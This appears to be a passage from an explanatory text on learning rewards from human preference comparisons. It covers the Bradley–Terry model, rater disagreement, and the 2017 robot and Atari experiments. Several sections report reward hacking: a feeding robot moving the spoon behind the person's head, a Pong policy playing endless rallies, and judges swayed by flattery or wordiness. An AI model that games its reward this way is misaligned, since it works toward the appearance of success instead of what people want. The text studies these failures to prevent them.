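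*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates how strong a preference is without asking the rater. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, and raters are more likely to agree with each other. Since some raters are quicker than others, the method ranks response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person. Training then encourages a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference ranks as stronger. In tests with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Real response times may be less helpful, because a rater can also be slow when a response is long.

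### Ties and superficial differences

Raters cannot always pick the better item in a pair. Christiano and colleagues let them answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. For "equally good" pairs, they split the label evenly between the clips, which trains the model to give them similar scores. They discarded the pairs that raters could not compare, because being unable to compare two clips is no reason to think their scores are close. For example, one function might be much faster and another much easier to read, and a rater who does not know how the program will be used has no basis for choosing. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the "equal" answers, because their training method could not learn from them.

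Forcing raters to choose between equally good responses does little harm if they choose at random, because their votes split evenly. It does more harm if they consistently choose by an irrelevant feature. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues studied this with language models as judges. They made the losing response in each pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. This reversed the judges' preference in about 35% of cases when they compared responses, but only 9% when they scored them separately. When both responses followed their instructions equally well, scoring produced a tie at least 85% of the time, while comparing produced one at most 7% of the time.

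Such tricks affect scores less, partly because scores are coarse, but coarse scores also miss real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs in which a model judge gave both responses the same score although one was better. When the judge compared them directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that whether comparing or scoring works better depends on the pair of responses. On ordinary responses, GPT-4o agreed with people 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring. On pairs designed to make the worse response look attractive, scoring was better, by 16 points for the older GPT-3.5 but by only 2 for GPT-4o. Having the judge assess each response separately before comparing them removed most of the disadvantage of comparing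 for the weaker models.

It is less clear how far people share this weakness. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex decisions by considering only part of the information. But Bansal and colleagues found examples of the opposite, in which human raters scored the denser response higher and then chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

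## The Bradley–Terry model: turning choices into a reward

When a rater picks the clear version of `average_pass` over the convoluted one, the dataset records only that choice, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each function. The usual method for converting choices into numbers comes from psychology and statistics and predates computers.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. He assumed that these impressions follow a bell curve around a fixed average. A person comparing two items picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the two averages are close, the item with the lower average often wins, so the share of wins shows how far apart the averages are.

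The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied a different formula in the 1920s, for working out the strength of players in a tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it again in 1952, and it now carries their names. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, each item has a positive strength w, and

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the principle that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. If three people choose tea for every one who chooses coffee, some may switch to juice when it is added to the menu, but the rest should still choose tea over coffee three to one.

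A reward model's score r is the logarithm of the strength, so w = exp(r). Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

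### From a noisy score to a probability

Thurstone's picture leads to the same curve if the noise has a different shape. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what this requires. Every response has a fixed true score, each rater perceives that score plus a personal bias, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), and e(A) and e(B) are the biases, the rater picks A whenever

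e(B) < e(A) + d

Suppose the biases are independent and follow the *Gumbel distribution*, which statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. The chance that a Gumbel bias falls below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Now write u for exp(−e(A)), which is always positive and has the probability density exp(−u). For a given u, the chance that B's bias is small enough for A to win is exp(−u × exp(−d)). Averaging over all values of u gives

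P(A preferred to B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−u) × exp(−u × exp(−d)) du = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = σ(d)

Bell-curve noise gives Thurstone's model instead. The choice between the two models makes little difference, because after rescaling their curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic curve to its convenience and better fit to data. The models' shared assumptions matter more. Both give each response a single score and assume that the noise is unrelated to what the responses contain.

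The size of the noise also sets the unit of the scores. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.72 to 1, and a gap of 2 means about 7.4 to 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula with a different unit, so a gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

### Fitting the scores

To train a reward model, developers run the formula backwards, since they know the choices and want the scores. A neural network gives each response a score, and training adjusts the network's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise, called the *loss*, is for each comparison

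loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the network scores the clear function 1.2 and the convoluted one 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the clear function is σ(1) = 0.731. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the rater does prefer it, and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the rater prefers the convoluted one.

The gradient tells the training algorithm how to change the scores. For a gap d between the preferred and the rejected response, it is

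- −(1 − σ(d)) with respect to the preferred response's score
- +(1 − σ(d)) with respect to the rejected response's score

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first score and lowers the second by equal amounts. The gradient with respect to each score has size 1 − σ(d), which is the probability the network gave to the opposite choice.

| Gap in favour of the rater's choice | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss | Push |
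|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

If training adjusted the scores directly and each step were half the gradient, a label that agrees with the network's ranking would move them from 1.2 and 0.2 to about 1.33 and 0.07. A label that disagrees would move them to about 0.83 and 0.57. Once the network is confident and right, another comparison of the same kind changes almost nothing. The largest changes come from choices to which the network gave a very low probability, and some of those choices are raters' mistakes.

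In a real network the scores can't move on their own, because every response's score depends on the same weights. The gradient with respect to the weights is

−(1 − σ(d)) × (∇r(preferred) − ∇r(rejected))

where ∇r is the direction in which changing the weights raises that response's score fastest. A step that raises the score of the clear function therefore also changes the scores of other functions that resemble it.

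Now suppose many raters compare the same two functions, and a share p of them prefers the clear one. The pushes in its favour add up to p × (1 − σ(d)) and those against it to (1 − p) × σ(d). They balance when σ(d) = p, which means that

d = log(p / (1 − p))

If 731 out of 1,000 raters prefer the clear function, the gap between the two scores settles at 1. If all 1,000 prefer it, every comparison widens the gap, so it keeps growing in ever smaller steps. Adding a small penalty on large scores or stopping training early keeps the gap finite.

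### What comparisons leave open

As with lenient and strict raters, adding a constant to every score changes no comparison, so comparisons determine only differences between scores. If raters only ever compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added for each prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a Python function that scores 1.2, and no particular score marks a response as acceptable. This doesn't matter when a policy only has to choose among responses to one prompt, because the constant shifts all their scores equally.

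Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when rewards are summed over runs of different lengths. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Yet both reward functions predict the same choices between clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is partly why researchers so often make every run the same length.

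The comparisons also have to link the items. If raters compare only function A with B and C with D, the results can't be used to rank A against C. One comparison between B and C would link the two pairs, because the gaps add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 0.5, then A leads C by 1.5, and the model predicts that 82% of raters would prefer A to C, even though nobody has compared them.

### What a neural reward model recovers

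Preference data for language models has very few comparisons linking the responses. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by letting people compare their answers. The ranking they describe covered 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical dataset for a reward model, each response appears in just one comparison, so 10,000 responses come with 5,000 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of N items takes on the order of N log N comparisons, or about 92,000 for 10,000 responses. With only one comparison per response, every winner's estimated score would grow without limit, and nothing would link the scores in one pair to those in another.

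Shared features connect responses that were never compared with each other. If functions with single-letter names keep losing comparisons, the network learns to give such functions lower scores, including ones no rater has seen. Statisticians were already using item features this way in the 1970s, computing each score as a weighted sum of the item's features.

Sun and colleagues prove that, as comparisons accumulate, the differences between a neural network's scores approach the true differences. The proof assumes that true scores exist and vary smoothly with the features, that raters' choices are rarely near certain, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes raters' choices correctly, so it is not evidence for the model itself.

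They also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate gaps between scores, because a system that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one only needs their order. They call this weaker aim *order consistency*. One simple way to pursue it is to train an ordinary classifier to predict, for each response separately, whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds then serve as the reward.

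Across more than 12,000 training runs, classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models at picking the best of 500 responses, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The labels came from existing reward models with artificial noise added, so the results show how the methods perform with random errors but not with the systematic errors people make. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. Such comparisons would also determine the constants between prompts, though a human rater might struggle to say whether a poem is better than a sorting function.

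Some training depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose one policy always gives a middling response, while another gives the best response half the time and the worst one otherwise. If the worst, middling and best responses score 0, 1 and 3, the second policy has the higher average (1.5 against 1). If the middling response scores 2 instead, the order is unchanged, but the first policy has the higher average (2 against 1.5). The gaps also matter when a KL penalty is subtracted from the reward, because a larger gap justifies a larger departure from the reference model.

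Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop the assumption that true scores exist. They start from the data, which contains, for any two responses, the share of comparisons each one wins. The Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these shares exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently of each other. The score is then

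r(x, y) = log(how often y appears among winners / how often y appears among losers)

A response that makes up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers would score log 3, or about 1.1.

When no set of scores can reproduce the shares, training finds the scores that minimise the average mismatch between predicted and actual shares, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developers collected. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the scores came close to this best fit whether or not the data followed the Bradley–Terry model. But the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average when the data did not follow the model, compared with 2.8 when they did.

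Pukdee and colleagues warn that the independence condition fails badly when someone makes the winning response by editing the losing one. Such pairs are common in programming, where a bug fix is an edited version of the faulty code. The Bradley–Terry model may still fit these pairs, but it isn't guaranteed to.

They also identify two properties that make preference data easier to learn from. The *margin* is the size of the score gaps, and *connectivity* is how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in later use. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and responses.

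| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, and models trained on them did worse than the one trained on SHP despite larger margins. Four datasets and one test set are limited evidence, but the pattern fits the theory.

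### When majorities go round in a circle

A single score per response implies that preferences can be put in order, and those of a group sometimes can't. Suppose three functions do the same job, and three equally large groups of raters rank them differently:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

Raters' preferences can form a cycle in which two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these proportions, a Bradley–Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by log 2, or about 0.69. This is impossible because A would then have to score 2.08 higher than itself. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, so it misses the cycle entirely.

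Equal scores are reasonable in one sense, because any strict ranking would override a two-to-one majority somewhere. But they allow a policy to write A every time, even though two-thirds of the raters prefer C. *Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this by replacing scores with a model that directly predicts the winner of each pair. It then looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In this example, that policy has to write each function a third of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that the solution matches a voting rule from the 1980s called maximal lotteries.

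### Pooling raters who disagree

Disagreement matters even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises American school students about college. Its developers ask users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which are aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

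Suppose 70% of users prefer an answer without the grants and gain 1 unit of benefit from it, while the other 30% are worse off with it. The fitted reward gap is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in favour of that answer, however much the other 30% lose.

| Minority's loss per person | Average benefit of leaving the grants out | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 | 0.85 |

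The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a 70–30 split comes from noise around a modest common preference. In this example nobody is uncertain, and the split comes from two groups with different needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the user's income *hidden context*, meaning something that affects the choice but is not in the reward model's input. Like Whitfill and Slocum, they prove a limit on what can be learned from choices alone. Even with unlimited data, choices are not always enough to rank responses by average benefit.

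They also show that if every pair comes up equally often and the scores are unrestricted, a Bradley–Terry model settles such disagreements by ranking responses by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A over B over C, and 40% rank them B over C over A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B ranks first even though most raters prefer A. Without C in the data, A would rank first. Raters can also benefit from lying, since the 60% could put A first by claiming to prefer C to B.

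In practice the model often does better than these examples suggest. If the hidden context affects every response in the same random way, the fitted order matches the order of average benefit. It also isn't obvious that strong preferences should always count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the choices don't show whether a minority's objection is trivial or grave, so developers can't take that into account.

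One approach is to have the reward model show where raters disagree. *Distributional preference learning* estimates a range of possible scores for each response, so a response that raters disagree about gets a wide range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

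| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs, ordinary training | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness pairs, ordinary training | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that are helpful by one standard but harmful by the other. When the researchers used the average of the range instead, the same model scored the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did.

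*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly uses a reward model that gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the ratings are continuous and have Gumbel noise of a fixed shape. The new model was 2.9–7.4% more accurate than earlier ones on standard tests, and its distribution of ratings for a response can have two peaks when raters are divided. Still, a distribution fitted to choices can't show how much the minority loses. The paper also adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which carry information that choices lack, but they changed the average test results by a point or less.

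### Overruling a unanimous preference

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model can rank a response below another that every rater considers worse when its score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. Borda count never does this. To adapt their counterexample to code, suppose the reward model's only features are how many comments a function has and how clear its names are, both measured relative to function C.

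| Function | Comments | Clarity of names |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Most raters value comments and clear names equally, so they rank function A over B over C. The rest dislike comments and don't care about names, so they rank C over B over A. The loss is lowest when the three scores are evenly spaced, which the model can achieve by rewarding comments and ignoring names.

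Adding a near-copy of each function makes six. The copy of C has slightly fewer comments and somewhat better names. The majority prefers the copy to C because the names more than make up for the comments, and the minority prefers it because it has fewer comments. Yet the reward model scores it below C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the rankings of all six functions in such an example.

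Hollender and Kraiczy explain that this happens because disagreements about very different functions have a large effect on the loss and hold the weights in place, while a unanimous choice between two nearly identical functions has almost no effect. They also prove that a more flexible model doesn't always solve the problem, since the same failure can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width from two units up, when the size of the weights is limited.

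These proofs use constructed examples to show that a failure is possible, but they don't show how often it happens in a large reward model. There are several possible remedies. Ge and colleagues design a voting rule that preserves unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that works on real preference data, including cycles, and violates these two conditions less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. In an idealised setting, the learned reward preserves unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large.

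### Judging rewards or judging decisions

The usual model for clips of behaviour adds up the rewards in each one and puts the two sums into the logistic curve. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge clips this way. They compare two clips. In the first, a car races towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no damage, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

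Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest return still available from a given point. Suppose a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100.

| Clip | V(start) | Sum of rewards | V(end) | Regret |
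|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

To test the idea, they taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid, with set costs and rewards in dollars. Fifty of these people then gave 1,812 preferences between pairs of short clips. Guessing would give an average loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62, equivalent to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 54%, and the regret model had a loss of 0.57, equivalent to about 57%. With small amounts of data, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often. With larger amounts, both models always did.

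Regret is harder to compute, since it requires an estimate of the best possible behaviour under a reward function that is still being learned. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful when they know less about the task than the policy does. The choice between the two models makes no difference for complete responses to the same prompt, because both responses start from the same point and nothing follows them, so the V terms cancel. It could matter if raters compare excerpts from a coding agent's work, because an agent that has spent ten minutes finding the cause of a bug may have no working code to show, while another has a quick patch that will have to be undone.

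### Rewarding what merely comes along

A reward model can predict choices well for the wrong reasons. Only the clear version of `average_pass` has a line at the top explaining what it does. If most preferred functions in a dataset have such a line, the network may reward the line itself. A policy could then earn a high score by putting an explanation on top of convoluted code. Length and flattery can raise scores in the same way.

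Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They generated preferences from a known true reward, trained reward models on 52,326 pairs, and then trained policies on the learned rewards.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
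|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the training runs for the feeding task, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model therefore learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the policy learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The reinforcement learning had worked, since this policy averaged 277 under the learned reward, compared with 124 for a policy that fed the person properly. The reward model also did predict new pairs with high accuracy, but those pairs came from the same kinds of runs as the training pairs, so they didn't reveal the mistake.

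A classifier or a regret model trained on the same clips could make the same mistake as the Bradley–Terry model, since the clips are consistent with both explanations. Removing irrelevant measurements from the input helped the robot that had to reach a target, but nobody can list every irrelevant feature of a program.

Better-chosen comparisons can distinguish between the explanations. To find out whether raters care about the explanatory line, developers could add it to the convoluted function and remove it from the clear one. Pukdee and colleagues warn about edited pairs like these, so a dataset made up mostly of them might have its own problems. Developers can also collect new comparisons while the policy is training. Once the robot starts moving the spoon behind the person's head, a rater can compare that with a successful feeding, which gives the reward model the example it was missing.

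## The 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games

Several research groups had trained policies on comparisons before 2017, mostly on problems that a few numbers can describe. One was a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets a monthly drug dose, and a higher dose shrinks the tumour but poisons the patient. An earlier reward function assigned −60 to the patient's death. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, call that number arbitrary and compare whole courses of treatment instead. They prefer a course that the patient survives to one that the patient doesn't. If the patient survives both, the better course must be at least as good on both toxicity and tumour size, and otherwise the two are incomparable. A program applied this rule, so no doctor made the comparisons.

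In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an expert, again a program, compare each new run with the best one so far. On the cancer problem and the mountain car (a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley), about 15 comparisons were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. A human expert would have had to watch every run to the end, and might have disliked only part of it.

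Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short clips. On the mountain car task, 50 pairs selected for how much the answer would change the program's estimate worked as well as more than 500 random pairs. Both clips in a pair had to start from the same state, so the method needed a simulator that could start anywhere and a designer who knew which starting points were worth showing. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, allowed for user mistakes and got a small humanoid robot to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons when the robot had only 13 possible states and 24 when it had 20.

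Christiano and colleagues kept the basic approach and applied it to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and to games where the policy's only input was screen images. They used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, so nobody had to design features by hand. One reviewer of the 2017 paper called its contributions "rather incremental", and another called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones. Both were fair descriptions of the algorithm, but nobody had shown that it would work at this scale.

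### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator or game, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from this behaviour and shows them to a rater, who picks the better clip or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
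3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the policy then learns from the updated model.

The reward model scores every time step separately. The sum of these scores is the clip's total, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two totals into the probability that the rater prefers one clip to the other. An Atari clip has 25 steps, so if the steps of one clip score 0.04 higher on average, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that the rater prefers that clip is 73%. The rater doesn't say which moment led to the choice, so the network has to learn this from many pairs. For example, raters may repeatedly prefer clips in which an enemy ship explodes.

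Since the reward changes while the policy trains, Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that had worked with changing rewards before. They also collected more comparisons early in training. A quarter of the robot comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The rate of new comparisons then fell steadily, reaching half its initial value after two million time steps. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model on early comparisons before the policy began to learn, because a policy that follows an untrained reward model may learn bad behavior that later training doesn't correct.

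### Averaging, disagreement and random answers

The system averaged the outputs of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. An error made by only one model therefore had less influence on the policy.

The program also used the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show the rater. It compared about ten candidate pairs for each one it showed, and picked those on which the models' predictions differed most. If the models give the left clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning, the rater's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three give it 0.8, the answer will probably add little information. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

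The formula for predicting choices assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. If d is the gap between the two clips' totals, the predicted chance that the rater picks the first clip is

P = 0.9 × σ(d) + 0.05

The plain Bradley–Terry model gives almost no probability to a mistake on an obvious pair, but people sometimes press the wrong key. The adjusted model keeps the predicted chance of the "wrong" answer from falling below 5%, which greatly reduces the effect of such mistakes on training. When a rater's choice contradicts a score gap of 4, the strength of the push on the scores is 0.98 under the plain model and 0.24 under the adjusted one. For a gap of 8, the adjusted push is only 0.006.

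Finally, the researchers shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. They could choose any average because the comparisons don't determine it. The fixed spread let them use the algorithms' usual settings for Atari.

### Tasks with a known reward

Eight robot tasks and seven Atari games came with reward functions, which the researchers hid from the policy and used to measure its success. They also removed clues to the reward. Some robot simulations end when the robot falls over, and a learner could infer part of the goal from this, so they replaced these endings with a penalty that the reward model had to learn. In the games, they blacked out the score.

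Contractors made most of the comparisons, taking 3 to 5 seconds for each. They received a sentence or two about each task and the instruction to "select the one in which better things happen". They also had to play each Atari game for five minutes first. As baselines, the researchers trained some policies on the true reward and others on *computed labels*, which came from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

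With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the built-in reward. Depending on the task, each human label was between half as effective and fully as effective as a label computed from that reward. Human labels did clearly better than computed ones only on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. Raters were instructed to care first about whether the robot was standing upright, which helped it learn. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

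The Atari games were harder. Computed labels gave mixed results:

| Game | Result with computed labels, compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | matched it or came close, with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | came close eventually, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | improved a lot but never matched it |
| Enduro | learned with difficulty, as did the policy trained on the true reward |

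In most games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of computed labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 computed labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels sometimes did worse because raters made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at uneven rates, which left too many labels covering the same stage of play. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) also name Breakout as a game where the system "failed to work at all".

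In Enduro, a racing game, training on human labels worked better than training on the game's own reward. A policy that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it has little to learn from. Raters tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, which in effect gave the policy a shaped reward. The policy trained on their labels performed about as well as DQN, a different algorithm trained on the game's score.

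Agents trained on computed labels also sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward, as they did slightly on the robot tasks with 1,400 labels. The reason is less obvious here, because the program that produced the labels used only the true reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the reward model also giving credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, which makes the reward easier to learn from. One reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a closer analysis. The published version of the paper adds two other possible causes, the scale of the rewards and the bonus for varied actions.

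Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip by the reward collected in it and also by something like its value, meaning how promising the situation is. Knox and colleagues' experiments on regret later supported a similar idea. The 2017 instructions were meant to prevent this by telling raters to consider only events they saw in the clip, but the Enduro raters seem to have rewarded promising positions anyway. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when developers treat such judgements as judgements about reward.

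These results are weaker evidence than the number of tasks suggests. Each result from human labels comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three or five. One of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks. More importantly, the instructions nearly stated the reward function. Raters of Hopper, for example, had to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right and use its height to break ties. The experiments show that people can convey a goal through comparisons when someone has already defined it. They provide much less evidence about goals that nobody can define, the main reason for using the method.

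### The backflip and other new behaviours

Only three of the tasks had no built-in reward, and here the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900, in less than an hour | flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, moves forward on one leg | 800, in less than an hour | learned |
| The Enduro car stays level with other cars | about 1,300 | stays almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of background confuse it |

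The Enduro task is a useful test because the game's own reward encourages overtaking, and the policy had to learn from people's choices that overtaking was as bad as being overtaken. No reward function was available to measure any of the three behaviours, so the evidence for them is a set of videos that people judged by eye.

According to OpenAI, Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while learning to flip. The 900 pairs of clips add up to 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of that experience. Christiano and colleagues estimate that a reward model reduces the amount of human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand.

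An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Judging 5,500 pairs takes a rater between 4.6 and 7.6 hours, which is 120 to 200 times less than watching all of the play would take. The saving is larger when measured in judgements, since there was only one comparison for about every 9,000 steps. The method had become affordable. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of an Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

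### Removing one part at a time

The researchers removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used computed labels for these tests, so the results show how well the reward model learned but not how well people judged.

In one test, the reward model learned to predict the true total reward of each clip instead of learning from comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made them hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The scores were perfectly accurate, so inconsistent raters could not have caused the advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare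 clips consistently than to score them, but they give no measurements of this.

Another test, on the robot tasks only, replaced clips with single frames. Getting the same results would have taken many more comparisons. A longer clip gives more information in total but less per frame. Raters need some time to understand what is happening in even the shortest clip, so making clips shorter than one or two seconds saved hardly any time. The study collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work by Akrour's group, which used whole runs, with less than ten times as much human effort.

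The most striking failure came from collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained policy loses many points and wins few, so the reward model probably learned much more from the early clips about missing the ball than about scoring.

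Leike and colleagues describe the rallies as reward hacking. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no rater has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate their value. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to reach those situations more often. New comparisons could correct the error, as with the feeding robot's spoon. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

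The reviewers also wanted to know how closely the learned reward matched the true one. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) examined this, along with reward hacking and the effect of wrong labels, in a follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They combined comparisons with expert demonstrations on nine Atari games. The policy beat imitation learning on seven and outperformed people on two, without using the games' rewards.

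### The gripper that seemed to hold an object

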